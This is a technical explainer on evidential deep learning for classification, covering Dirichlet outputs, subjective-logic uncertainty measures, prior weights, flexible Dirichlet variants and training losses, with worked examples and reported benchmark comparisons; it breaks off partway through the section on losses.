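# Evidential deep learning: how a classifier reports evidence and uncertainty, and why its evidence can fall to zero

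## Background: class probabilities, ignorance and the Dirichlet distribution

Evidential deep learning is a family of methods for training neural networks to output both a prediction and an estimate of how much support it has. In classification, where an input such as a photograph is assigned to one of K classes, an ordinary network outputs one probability per class. An evidential network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. These amounts determine a probability distribution over the possible vectors of class probabilities for that input, and the distribution is wide when there is little evidence. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) introduced the method in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. They wanted a classifier trained on handwritten digits to be able to output "I do not know" when given an image of a cat. Zero evidence is the intended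 output for the cat, but on a labelled training example it can stop the network from learning anything from the label.

### Softmax and what it leaves out

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, the logit $o_k$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(o_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(o_j)}$$

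Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the labelled class. The loss is zero when the label has probability one and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Sensoy and colleagues point out that this is maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the best-fitting probabilities but gives no variance for them.

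Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 2, 1 and 0. The overall level of the logits might carry information about how much the input resembles the training data, but softmax discards it.

The loss of information matters most when the class probabilities are equal. The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) describes a problem with two classes whose data form two overlapping clusters. If a new point receives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, it may lie in the overlap, where both classes occur, or the model may be unable to tell which class is right, and the probabilities don't distinguish between these cases.

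Strange inputs often do not produce flat probabilities, so a user cannot rely on a flat vector to flag them. Sensoy and colleagues trained LeNet, a small image network, on the MNIST set of handwritten digits and gradually rotated an image of the digit 1. The softmax network classified the image as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, both with quite high probability. Their evidential version lowered its class probabilities and reported rising uncertainty from about 50 degrees on.

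### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcomes. Someone who has rolled a fair die ten thousand times cannot predict the next roll better than a beginner. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as when a newcomer to a town does not know how often the local bus runs late. A month of commuting would teach them this.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, call uncertainty aleatoric when it is irreducible within the chosen modelling framework. Even the die is deterministic to an observer with enough microscopic information about the throw, and is random only in a description that leaves those details out. They make an exception for quantum mechanics, where physical law makes the randomness irreducible. They count an input from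 outside the training domain as a source of epistemic uncertainty, because the doubt is about whether the model applies. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, put this case in a separate category, distributional uncertainty. Papers on evidential methods use both conventions, which is one reason they can disagree about what the methods measure.

For a prediction $y$ at input $x$, after training on data $D$, the law of total variance separates the two parts:

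$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, \theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \theta]\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, which the data only partly determine. The first term is aleatoric and the second epistemic. Suppose two equally plausible networks estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. If both estimates are 0.5, the total variance is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If one estimate is 0.1 and the other 0.9, the average is still 0.5 and the total variance is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is now epistemic because the estimates differ.

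Bayesian neural networks and ensembles estimate the epistemic part by producing such disagreement. A Bayesian network keeps a probability distribution over its weights, draws several sets of weights from it and averages their predictions. Monte Carlo dropout, an approximation that needs less computation, repeats the forward pass (the computation from input to output) with random units switched off. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) still treats deep ensembles as the reference standard. However, an ensemble of M networks needs M times the computation, memory and storage of one, and M = 5 is common. The usual variational form of a Bayesian network doubles the number of learnable parameters and needs repeated sampling at prediction time. These requirements can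 make both methods impractical for a large model or a device that must respond quickly. An evidential network trains once and makes one forward pass per input.

With only one set of weights, there is no distribution over weights, so the second term of the variance formula drops out. Ulmer and colleagues note that evidential methods must instead represent epistemic uncertainty through the spread of a distribution that the network outputs.

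### The Dirichlet distribution

With three classes, every probability vector corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each corner gives one class probability one, and the centre gives all three classes a third. Mathematicians call this set of points the simplex, for any number of classes. A softmax classifier selects one point. A second-order distribution spreads probability over the whole set, and the Dirichlet is the usual choice because its main quantities have simple formulas. Its density at a vector $p$ is

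$$\mathrm{Dir}(p \mid \alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(S)}{\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Gamma(\alpha_k)} \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to real numbers. The positive numbers $\alpha_k$ are the concentration parameters, one per class, and their sum $S$ is the Dirichlet strength. The mean and variance of each class probability are

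$$\hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(p_k) = \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}$$

The ratios between the concentration parameters therefore determine the average prediction. For a given average, the sum of the parameters determines how tightly the distribution clusters around it.

The parameters can also be read as counts. If a Dirichlet with parameters $\alpha_k$ describes an observer's prior beliefs, and the observer then sees $N_k$ cases of each class, Bayes' rule gives another Dirichlet with parameters $\alpha_k + N_k$. Statisticians call a prior with this property conjugate, and they call its parameters pseudo-counts because they act like earlier observations. Jøsang, in *Belief Calculus*, works through an example of an urn holding red and black balls in unknown proportions. With two classes, the Dirichlet is the Beta distribution, and starting parameters of 1 and 1 make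 every proportion equally likely. An observer draws eight balls, seven of them red, and the parameters become 8 and 2. The expected share of red is now 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Ten times as many draws in the same ratio would raise the expected share only to 0.87 but would cut the standard deviation to 0.04.

Three settings for three classes cover the situations that a softmax vector runs together or leaves out:

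| Shape | Concentration parameters | Mean probabilities | Standard deviation, first class | Intended reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.24 | No information about the input |
| Peaked at one class | 28, 1, 1 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.04 | Strong support for the first class |
| Concentrated at the centre | 10, 10, 10 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.08 | Strong support for a three-way tie |

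The flat and centred distributions have strengths of 3 and 30 respectively, but they have the same mean, so a softmax output would be the same for both.

Malinin and Gales, who developed a parallel Dirichlet method in the same year as Sensoy and colleagues, showed that ordinary cross-entropy training leaves the Dirichlet's strength $S$ unconstrained. If $\alpha_k = \exp(o_k)$, the mean of the Dirichlet is the softmax of the logits. Adding a constant to every logit multiplies every $\alpha_k$ by the same factor, which changes $S$ but not the mean. Cross-entropy depends only on the mean, so a Dirichlet output is useful only with a loss that also constrains $S$.

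Ulmer and colleagues use measurements of iris petals from three species to illustrate how a Dirichlet network should ideally behave, comparing one with a 50-member ensemble and with 50 dropout passes. At a test point where two species overlap, the Dirichlet network placed its density between those two classes. At another point, far from all the data and roughly equidistant from the three groups, its density was almost uniform, while the ensemble and the dropout model still favoured two of the species. The example covers only three chosen points in a small dataset, so it doesn't show how reliable this behaviour is. Ulmer and colleagues also warn in their survey that ordinary training does not push Dirichlet networks towards these idealised shapes.

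### Subjective logic and its roots

The vocabulary of evidence and belief comes from Dempster–Shafer theory. Arthur Dempster proposed a model of upper and lower probabilities in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer later developed it into a general theory of evidence. The theory divides a total belief mass of one among sets of possibilities, rather than only among individual ones as ordinary probability does. For example, a witness who saw that a car was either red or orange can assign mass to that pair without splitting it between the two colours. Mass on the full set of possibilities, called the frame of discernment, represents ignorance because it does not commit the holder to any narrower set.

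Subjective logic, which Jøsang developed, keeps a simple part of this scheme. In the form that evidential classifiers use, mass may go to single classes or to the full set and nowhere in between. An opinion then consists of a belief mass $b_k$ for each class and one uncertainty mass $u$, all non-negative, with

$$u + \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k = 1$$

An opinion also has a base rate $a_k$ for each class, which is the probability of that class without any evidence. Dividing the uncertainty mass among the classes in proportion to their base rates gives ordinary probabilities, $\hat p_k = b_k + a_k u$. The scheme is not specific to neural networks. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) uses the same beliefs, uncertainty and base rates to record human annotators' opinions about a label.

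Every opinion with some uncertainty left in it corresponds to exactly one Dirichlet distribution, once the base rates and a prior weight $W$ are fixed. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the conversion in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{W b_k}{u} + W a_k$$

The first term is the evidence $e_k$ for the class, and the second is the value of $\alpha_k$ when there is no evidence. The standard evidential classifier gives all classes the same base rate, $1/K$, and sets $W = K$. Then $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$, the belief mass is $b_k = e_k/S$, and the uncertainty mass, also called vacuity, is $u = K/S$. In the urn example, seven red balls and one black ball give belief masses of 0.7 and 0.1 and an uncertainty mass of 0.2.

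Sensoy and colleagues give an example with ten classes. An opinion with belief 0.8 in the first class and uncertainty $u = 0.2$ has strength $10/0.2 = 50$, and the evidence for the first class is $50 \times 0.8 = 40$. The Dirichlet parameters are 41 for that class and 1 for each of the others. With no evidence, every parameter is 1, the distribution is flat and $u = 1$.

The size of $u$ depends on the prior weight $W$ as well as on the evidence. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes variants that treat $W$ as adjustable, and a proposal to fix it at a small constant such as 2. For the same 40 units of evidence, $W = 2$ gives $u = 2/42$, or about 0.05, compared with 0.2 under the standard choice. Values of $u$ are comparable between models only if the models set $W$ by the same convention.

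The value of $u$ also does not measure conflict in the evidence. In the table above, the distribution peaked at one class and the one concentrated at the centre both have $u = 0.1$, although the first strongly supports one class and the second supports three equally. Gao and colleagues list a separate measure, dissonance, for uncertainty from conflicting evidence.

The eight balls drawn from the urn were real observations, for which the Bayesian update is exact. An evidential network instead computes its evidence from the input with a learned function, so Liu and colleagues describe evidence as input-dependent pseudo-counts. Whether 40 units of evidence mean anything like 40 observations depends on how the network was trained.

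### Measuring predictions and uncertainty

Researchers judge these models mainly on three measures. Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model gives the correct class the highest probability. It does not measure how high that probability is.

Expected calibration error (ECE) does. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the predicted class, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

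$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\,\big|$$

Here $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $m$. A bin with average confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8 contributes a gap of 0.1, weighted by its share of the predictions. A lower total means better calibration. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the result is sensitive to the choice of bins, and that good calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts how a classifier behaves when the data change.

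The third measure tests whether a model can detect unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), inputs. The evaluator mixes ordinary test inputs with inputs from another source and gives each an uncertainty score, such as $u$. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, so a high AUROC does not show that the scores are of sensible size. The result also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the evaluator picks, since letters are easier to tell from digits than one style of digit is from another.

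In their first experiments, Sensoy and colleagues reported 99.3% accuracy on MNIST for the evidential network and 99.4% for a softmax network. On five of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they reported 83% for the evidential network, 76% for softmax and 84% for Monte Carlo dropout. These figures count predictions with no evidence as errors. When the researchers discarded predictions whose $u$ exceeded a threshold, accuracy on the rest rose as they lowered the threshold, eventually reaching 100%. They also tested unfamiliar inputs, using images of letters and the five held-out CIFAR-10 classes. The evidential network's predictions on these were closer to uniform than those of the softmax, dropout, ensemble and Bayesian baselines. To treat all the methods alike, they scored this comparison by the entropy of the class probabilities, which measures how evenly the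 probabilities are spread. The comparison therefore tested the mean of the Dirichlet but not $u$, the quantity that distinguishes the method.

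## From logits to evidence to a statement of uncertainty

An evidential classifier has the same layers as an ordinary one up to the logits. The last linear layer multiplies a vector of learned features by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class, which gives the logits $o_1, \dots, o_K$. An ordinary classifier then applies softmax. An evidential classifier instead applies a function $\varphi$, which never returns a negative number, to each logit separately, and computes everything else from the results:

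$$e_k = \varphi(o_k), \qquad \alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k$$

$$\hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

These steps contain no weights, so the standard evidential network has exactly as many parameters as its softmax counterpart.

In the ten-class example from Sensoy and colleagues, the first class has 40 units of evidence and the strength is 50, so the predicted probability of that class is 41/50, or 0.82. This is slightly more than its belief of 0.8 because each class's probability is its belief plus a tenth of the vacuity, which is 0.2 here. The other nine classes each have a belief of 0 and a probability of 0.02. With no evidence for any class, every probability is 0.1 and the vacuity is 1.

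Vacuity also limits how confident a prediction can be. No class can have a probability above

$$1 - \frac{K-1}{K}\,u$$

and a class reaches this limit only when it has all the evidence. In the example the limit is 0.82. A ten-class network that gives its top class a probability of 0.95 must have a vacuity of 0.056 or less. The reverse does not hold, since a network with very low vacuity can still divide its probability among several classes.

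### Turning logits into evidence

Three activation functions are common:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(o) = \max(0, o), \qquad \mathrm{SoftPlus}(o) = \log(1 + e^{o}), \qquad \exp(o) = e^{o}$$

ReLU sets every negative logit to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. SoftPlus is a smooth version of ReLU, nearly equal to the logit when the logit is large and close to zero when it is very negative. The exponential also approaches zero for negative logits but grows much faster for positive ones. Forty units of evidence require a logit of 40 under ReLU or SoftPlus, but only 3.7 under the exponential.

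Softmax cannot distinguish logits of 2, 1 and 0 from logits of 12, 11 and 10. All three evidential activations can, though they treat the difference in different ways:

| Logits | Activation | Evidence | Predicted probabilities | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | ReLU | 2, 1, 0 | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 2, 1, 0 | SoftPlus | 2.13, 1.31, 0.69 | 0.44, 0.32, 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 2, 1, 0 | Exponential | 7.39, 2.72, 1 | 0.59, 0.26, 0.14 | 0.21 |
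| 12, 11, 10 | ReLU or SoftPlus | 12, 11, 10 | 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 12, 11, 10 | Exponential | 162,755, 59,874, 22,026 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.00001 |

With ReLU or SoftPlus, raising all the logits by 10 makes the prediction flatter and the vacuity lower, because every class now has a large and nearly equal amount of evidence. With the exponential, the same change multiplies all the evidence by about 22,000. The 1 added to each concentration parameter then hardly matters, so the probabilities are close to the softmax values.

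The activations also differ in how a network can report ignorance. With ReLU, any set of logits at or below zero gives exactly zero evidence and a vacuity of exactly 1. SoftPlus and the exponential only approach it. If all ten logits of a ten-class network are 0, the vacuity is 0.59 under SoftPlus and 0.5 under the exponential, and the logits must fall to about −4.6 before it reaches 0.99. (The slopes of the three functions near zero evidence differ too, which matters for training.)

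*Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2026) describes two further variations. One is an adaptive SoftPlus, $\log(\beta_k + \gamma_k e^{o})$, in which the network learns $\beta_k$ and $\gamma_k$ for each class. The other omits the added 1, so that $\alpha_k = e_k$. The paper also limits the range of the logits, because the exponential of a large logit would overflow.

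Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, compared the three common activations in Re-EDL, their simplified evidential classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and measured how well it detected images from six other collections, including house numbers (SVHN), traffic signs, faces and food. They scored detection by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), on a scale of 0 to 100, with familiar images as the positive class. Higher is better, as with AUROC, but random guessing scores roughly the percentage of familiar images in the mix, so scores on different collections are not directly comparable.

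SoftPlus did best, with 90.1% accuracy and an average AUPR of 85.5. The exponential had nearly the same accuracy, 89.8%, but an AUPR of 82.4. ReLU had 83.6% accuracy and an AUPR of 81.8. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.1 points over repeated training runs, compared with 0.3 or less for the other two. The SoftPlus figures match a run with a slightly tuned prior weight. With the standard weight, SoftPlus reached 90.2% accuracy and an AUPR of 85.1, so it still ranks first.

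Chen and colleagues also tested which part of the output layer helps. A softmax network trained with squared error had an average AUPR of 81.3. Replacing the exponential with SoftPlus alone raised this to 83.5, adding a constant to the evidence alone raised it to 82.4, and making both changes raised it to 85.5. Accuracy stayed near 90% throughout. They explain that both changes preserve information in the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. With cross-entropy as the loss, switching from softmax to the evidential output raised the AUPR from 80.3 to 84.6, so the benefit does not depend on squared error.

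### Ignorance, conflict and the readings that detect them

Suppose a three-class network outputs evidence of 20, 20 and 0. The strength is 43 and the vacuity is 3/43, or about 0.07. The vacuity is low because the total evidence is large, even though that evidence supports the first two classes equally.

Dissonance is the measure in subjective logic for this kind of conflict. It starts from the balance between two belief masses,

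$$\mathrm{Bal}(b_j, b_k) = 1 - \frac{|b_j - b_k|}{b_j + b_k}$$

which is 1 when the two are equal and falls towards 0 as one outweighs the other. If either belief is zero, the balance counts as zero. Dissonance compares each class with its rivals, giving more weight to the stronger ones, and adds up the results in proportion to belief:

$$\mathrm{diss} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k \, \frac{\sum_{j \neq k} b_j \,\mathrm{Bal}(b_j, b_k)}{\sum_{j \neq k} b_j}$$

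A class contributes nothing to the dissonance if no other class has any belief. In the example, the first two beliefs are both 20/43, or 0.465, and their balance is 1, so each contributes its full value and the dissonance is 0.93. Dissonance can never exceed the total belief, $1 - u$, so it cannot be high when the uncertainty $u$ is close to 1.

Mutual information takes a different approach. Let $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ be the entropy of a probability vector. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy under the Dirichlet:

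$$I = H(\hat p) - \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[H(p)\big]$$

Mutual information measures how much it would help, on average, to learn the true class probabilities before predicting the label. For evidence of 20, 20 and 0, the entropy of the expected probabilities is 0.79 and the expected entropy is 0.77, so the mutual information is only 0.02. The network already splits nearly all the probability equally between two classes, and more precise probabilities would hardly improve the prediction. With no evidence, the entropies are 1.10 and 0.83, and the difference is 0.27. Liu and colleagues show that mutual information approaches $(K-1)/(2S)$ as the strength $S$ grows. At high strength, it is therefore nearly proportional to vacuity and ranks inputs in almost the same order.

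Differential entropy measures how widely the Dirichlet's density is spread over the simplex:

$$h = \log B(\alpha) + (S-K)\,\psi(S) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\alpha_k - 1)\,\psi(\alpha_k)$$

Here $B(\alpha) = \prod_k \Gamma(\alpha_k)/\Gamma(S)$, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of $\log \Gamma$. The differential entropy is highest for the flat distribution and can be negative, so only comparisons between its values are meaningful.

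| Evidence | Predicted probabilities | Vacuity | Dissonance | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.27 | −0.69 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 0.43, 0.43, 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.13 | −1.39 |
| 20, 20, 0 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.02 | −3.94 |
| 40, 0, 0 | 0.95, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.02 | −5.52 |

Vacuity and mutual information are high when evidence is scarce, but neither separates the last two rows. Dissonance separates them clearly, but it is zero both for complete ignorance and for a well-supported prediction. Differential entropy falls as evidence accumulates, and for the same total evidence, it is lower when one class has all of it.

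Conflict can also result from a training failure. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki trained a network on a small dataset with many classes and introduced one of its regularisers too abruptly. The network raised the evidence for every class by the same amount, so its predictions became uniform and its accuracy fell to chance while $S$ grew without limit. Vacuity approaches zero in such a network, so a user who checked only vacuity would conclude that its guesses had strong support.

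In practice, the choice of reading can make little difference. When Chen and colleagues tested how well a standard evidential network separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, the highest class probability, vacuity, differential entropy and mutual information all gave an AUPR of 82.3. A likely reason is the training penalty on evidence for the wrong classes. On test images, 99% of this network's evidence went to the labelled class. When one class has all the evidence, the highest probability equals the limit $1 - u(K-1)/K$, so it adds no information to vacuity. With Re-EDL, which omits the penalty, the highest probability scored 87.8 and vacuity scored 89.9.

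### The prior weight

With equal base rates, the prior weight $W$ adds a constant $W/K$ to the evidence for each class. The vacuity is then

$$u = \frac{W}{W + \sum_k e_k}$$

and it falls to one half when the total evidence equals $W$. Because the standard method sets $W = K$, the same vacuity requires more evidence when there are more classes. A vacuity of 0.1 needs total evidence of $9K$, which is 90 units for ten classes and 900 for a hundred. With $W = 2$ it would need 18 units for any number of classes.

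The prior weight also affects the predictions. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *R-EDL*, give the example of a hundred-class network that outputs 100 units of evidence for one class and none for the other 99. The standard formula gives that class a probability of 101/200, or about 0.5. They call this highly counter-intuitive, since all the evidence is for that class. A probability of 0.9 would take 890 units, compared with 80 in a ten-class problem.

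With a very small $W$, predictions depend almost entirely on the proportions of evidence, so one unit for a single class gives nearly the same prediction as a thousand. With a large $W$, predictions stay close to uniform until a lot of evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues therefore tune $\lambda = W/K$, the constant added to each class's evidence, on validation data. In the hundred-class example, lowering $\lambda$ to 0.1 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.91.

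When $\lambda$ is below 1, the Dirichlet with no evidence is no longer flat. It places most of its density near the corners of the simplex, as if one class were nearly certain but not yet identified. The average prediction is still uniform. The formula for vacuity also has to change. The R-EDL paper kept $u = K/S$, which equals 10 at zero evidence when $\lambda = 0.1$ and so cannot be a share of belief mass. In the later paper, Chen and colleagues use $\lambda K/S$, which restores a maximum of 1. The two formulas differ only by a constant factor, so detection scores are the same under both.

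R-EDL's only other change is to drop a term of the training loss that reduces the variance of the Dirichlet. On CIFAR-10, with $\lambda = 0.1$, Chen and colleagues reported 90.1% accuracy for R-EDL against 83.6% for the standard method. AUPR, with SVHN as the unfamiliar data, rose from 79.1 to 85.0. Freeing $\lambda$ alone gave an AUPR of 84.0 and dropping the variance term alone gave 83.2, so the gains overlap. Accuracy stayed between 90.0% and 90.2% for the values of $\lambda$ tested from 0.06 to 0.5, but fell to 88.5% at the standard value of 1 and to 83.1% at 0.01. With the variance term dropped, $\lambda = 1$ gave slightly higher accuracy than the tuned value in a test with ten classes and five training images per class.

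The successor paper gives a lower estimate of what the prior weight contributes. When Chen and colleagues retrained the standard method under the same conditions as their own method, it reached 88.5% accuracy and an AUPR of 82.3 on SVHN, which reduced R-EDL's advantage on SVHN from 5.9 points to 2.7. Beyond R-EDL's changes, Re-EDL removes the penalty on evidence for the wrong classes, and it uses $\lambda = 0.8$ on CIFAR-10. Averaged over the six unfamiliar collections, the standard method scored 82.3, R-EDL 83.7 and Re-EDL 85.5.

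Restoring the penalty to Re-EDL lowered that average by 1.7 points, and restoring the variance term lowered it by 1.0. Restoring $\lambda = 1$ lowered it by only 0.3, well within the variation between training runs. Most of the improvement therefore came from the changes to the loss. The case for a free prior weight is stronger when there are many classes, because the standard choice distorts probabilities most then, but CIFAR-10 has only ten. Chen and colleagues say they have no theory of what determines the best weight, and they changed theirs from 0.1 to 0.8 when they changed the loss.

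Re-EDL compares well on detection with methods that need more computation. A single Re-EDL network averaged 85.5, above the 84.5 of a five-member deep ensemble and just below the 85.9 of a 25-member one. The five-member ensemble was more accurate, at 92.6% against Re-EDL's 90.1%.

### A distribution with more than one peak

A standard evidential network can represent conflict between classes only in a limited way. With evidence of 20, 20 and 0, the Dirichlet has a single peak, where the first two classes each have a probability of one half. This suits an input whose label is inherently random, with an equal chance of either class. But when an image is clearly either a 7 or a 9 and the model cannot tell which, the density should have two peaks, one near the corner for each digit.

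Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, replace the Dirichlet with the flexible Dirichlet, which allows this. Their network outputs concentration parameters $\alpha_k$, a set of allocation probabilities $q_k$ that sum to one, and a positive number $\tau$. A draw from the distribution first selects a class $k$ with probability $q_k$, then adds $\tau$ to that class's concentration parameter and samples from the resulting Dirichlet. The density is therefore a mixture,

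$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \,\mathrm{Dir}(p \mid \alpha + \tau \mathbf{1}_k), \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k + \tau q_k}{\alpha_0 + \tau}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k$$

where $\mathbf{1}_k$ is a vector with a 1 for class $k$ and zeros elsewhere.

For example, let $\alpha = (1, 1, 1)$, $\tau = 18$ and $q = (0.5, 0.5, 0)$. Half the mixture is a Dirichlet with parameters $(19, 1, 1)$, concentrated near the first corner, and the other half is a Dirichlet with parameters $(1, 19, 1)$, concentrated near the second. The average prediction is $(0.48, 0.48, 0.05)$. An ordinary Dirichlet with parameters $(10, 10, 1)$ has the same average, but its standard deviation for the probability of the first class is 0.11, compared with 0.43 for the mixture. Only the flexible version can represent both distributions.

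The standard output, an ordinary Dirichlet with parameters $\alpha$, is the special case of the mixture in which $\tau = 1$ and each $q_k$ equals $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$. Yoon and Kim state that the number of peaks equals the number of classes with a non-zero $q_k$, but this special case can have only one peak even though several $q_k$ are non-zero. That number is better read as a count of the mixture's components, which merge when $\tau$ is small. Yoon and Kim also show that the average prediction is a weighted blend of an evidential prediction, $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, and a softmax prediction, $q_k$. The respective weights, $\alpha_0/(\alpha_0+\tau)$ and $\tau/(\alpha_0+\tau)$, vary with the input.

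With VGG-16, a standard image network, the extra outputs made prediction only 1.3% slower than with the ordinary evidential method. On an ambiguous handwritten 9 that resembles a 7, the flexible distribution had separate peaks for the two digits, while the ordinary one had a single peak favouring one class.

On the long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, in which some classes have far fewer training images than others, Yoon and Kim reported an AUPR of 62.6 on SVHN under the heavier imbalance, against 52.9 for the best competing method. With all hundred classes of CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 45.9% for the standard evidential network and 66.4% for the best evidential competitor. The results on ordinary CIFAR-10 can be set beside those of the earlier methods, all with VGG-16:

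| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUPR, SVHN unfamiliar | AUPR, CIFAR-100 unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as in the R-EDL paper | 83.6 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| Standard, as retrained for the Re-EDL paper | 88.5 | 82.3 | 87.1 |
| R-EDL | 90.1 | 85.0 | 87.7 |
| Re-EDL | 90.1 | 89.9 | 88.3 |
| Flexible | 91.2 | 91.2 | 88.4 |

Yoon and Kim took their CIFAR-10 baselines from earlier papers, including the weaker figures for the standard method, and their main tables omit Re-EDL. On SVHN, their method gains 12 points over the figures they report for the standard method, but 1.3 points over Re-EDL, which is about the standard deviation between runs. On CIFAR-100, their method and Re-EDL are practically equal.

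Besides changing the distribution, the flexible method uses the exponential activation, a different loss and spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly the network's layers can amplify changes in their input. An experiment with Dirty-MNIST, which mixes clear and ambiguous digits, helps to separate the effect of the distribution from that of the other changes. With pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar data, the standard method had an AUPR of 92.2 and the full flexible method 99.8. When Yoon and Kim fixed $\tau$ and $q$ at the values that turn the mixture back into an ordinary Dirichlet, the score was 97.9. About three quarters of the improvement came from the other changes, and the richer distribution added the remaining 1.9 points.

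These comparisons use small images and at most a hundred classes. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard evidential method was worse than an ordinary single network at choosing which predictions to withhold.

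## The training losses and the penalty on misleading evidence

Training labels do not include amounts of evidence. A handwritten 7 is labeled "7", but the label does not specify whether the network should assign 4 units of evidence or 400. The network has to learn the amount indirectly, from a loss that compares its Dirichlet distribution with the label.

The 1 in $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ makes this possible. In the earlier ten-class example, it took 40 units of evidence to raise a class's probability from 0.1 to 0.82. A loss that rewards probability on the label therefore rewards evidence for that label. When similar images carry different labels, evidence for either class lowers the loss on some images and raises it on others, so producing evidence reduces the overall loss by less.

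### Three losses

Sensoy and colleagues derived three losses, all of which average over the Dirichlet. The averages have exact formulas, so training needs no random sampling.

One option is to ask how probable the Dirichlet makes the observed label $y$. If the class probabilities were known to be $p$, the label would have probability $p_y$. Averaging $p_y$ over the Dirichlet gives its mean, $\alpha_y/S$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that:

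$$L_{\log} = -\log \int p_y \,\mathrm{Dir}(p \mid \alpha)\,dp = \log S - \log \alpha_y$$

This is the negative log marginal likelihood, and it equals the ordinary cross-entropy of the average prediction.

Another option is to compute the cross-entropy for each possible $p$ and then average:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_y\big] = \psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_y)$$

The digamma functions come from the constant that makes the Dirichlet density integrate to one:

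$$\log \int \prod_{k} p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}\,dp = \sum_{k} \log\Gamma(\alpha_k) - \log\Gamma(S)$$

The derivative of the left side with respect to $\alpha_y$ is the average of $\log p_y$, and the derivative of the right side is $\psi(\alpha_y) - \psi(S)$. When the parameters are whole numbers, the loss is $1/\alpha_y + 1/(\alpha_y+1) + \dots + 1/(S-1)$. It is always larger than $L_{\log}$, because very small values of $p_y$ make $-\log p_y very large and raise its average.

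The last option uses the squared distance between $p$ and the label vector, which has $y_k = 1$ for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. The average of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so the loss splits into an error term and a variance term:

$$L_{\mathrm{SE}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[(\hat p_k - y_k)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p_k)\Big], \qquad \mathrm{Var}(p_k) = \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}$$

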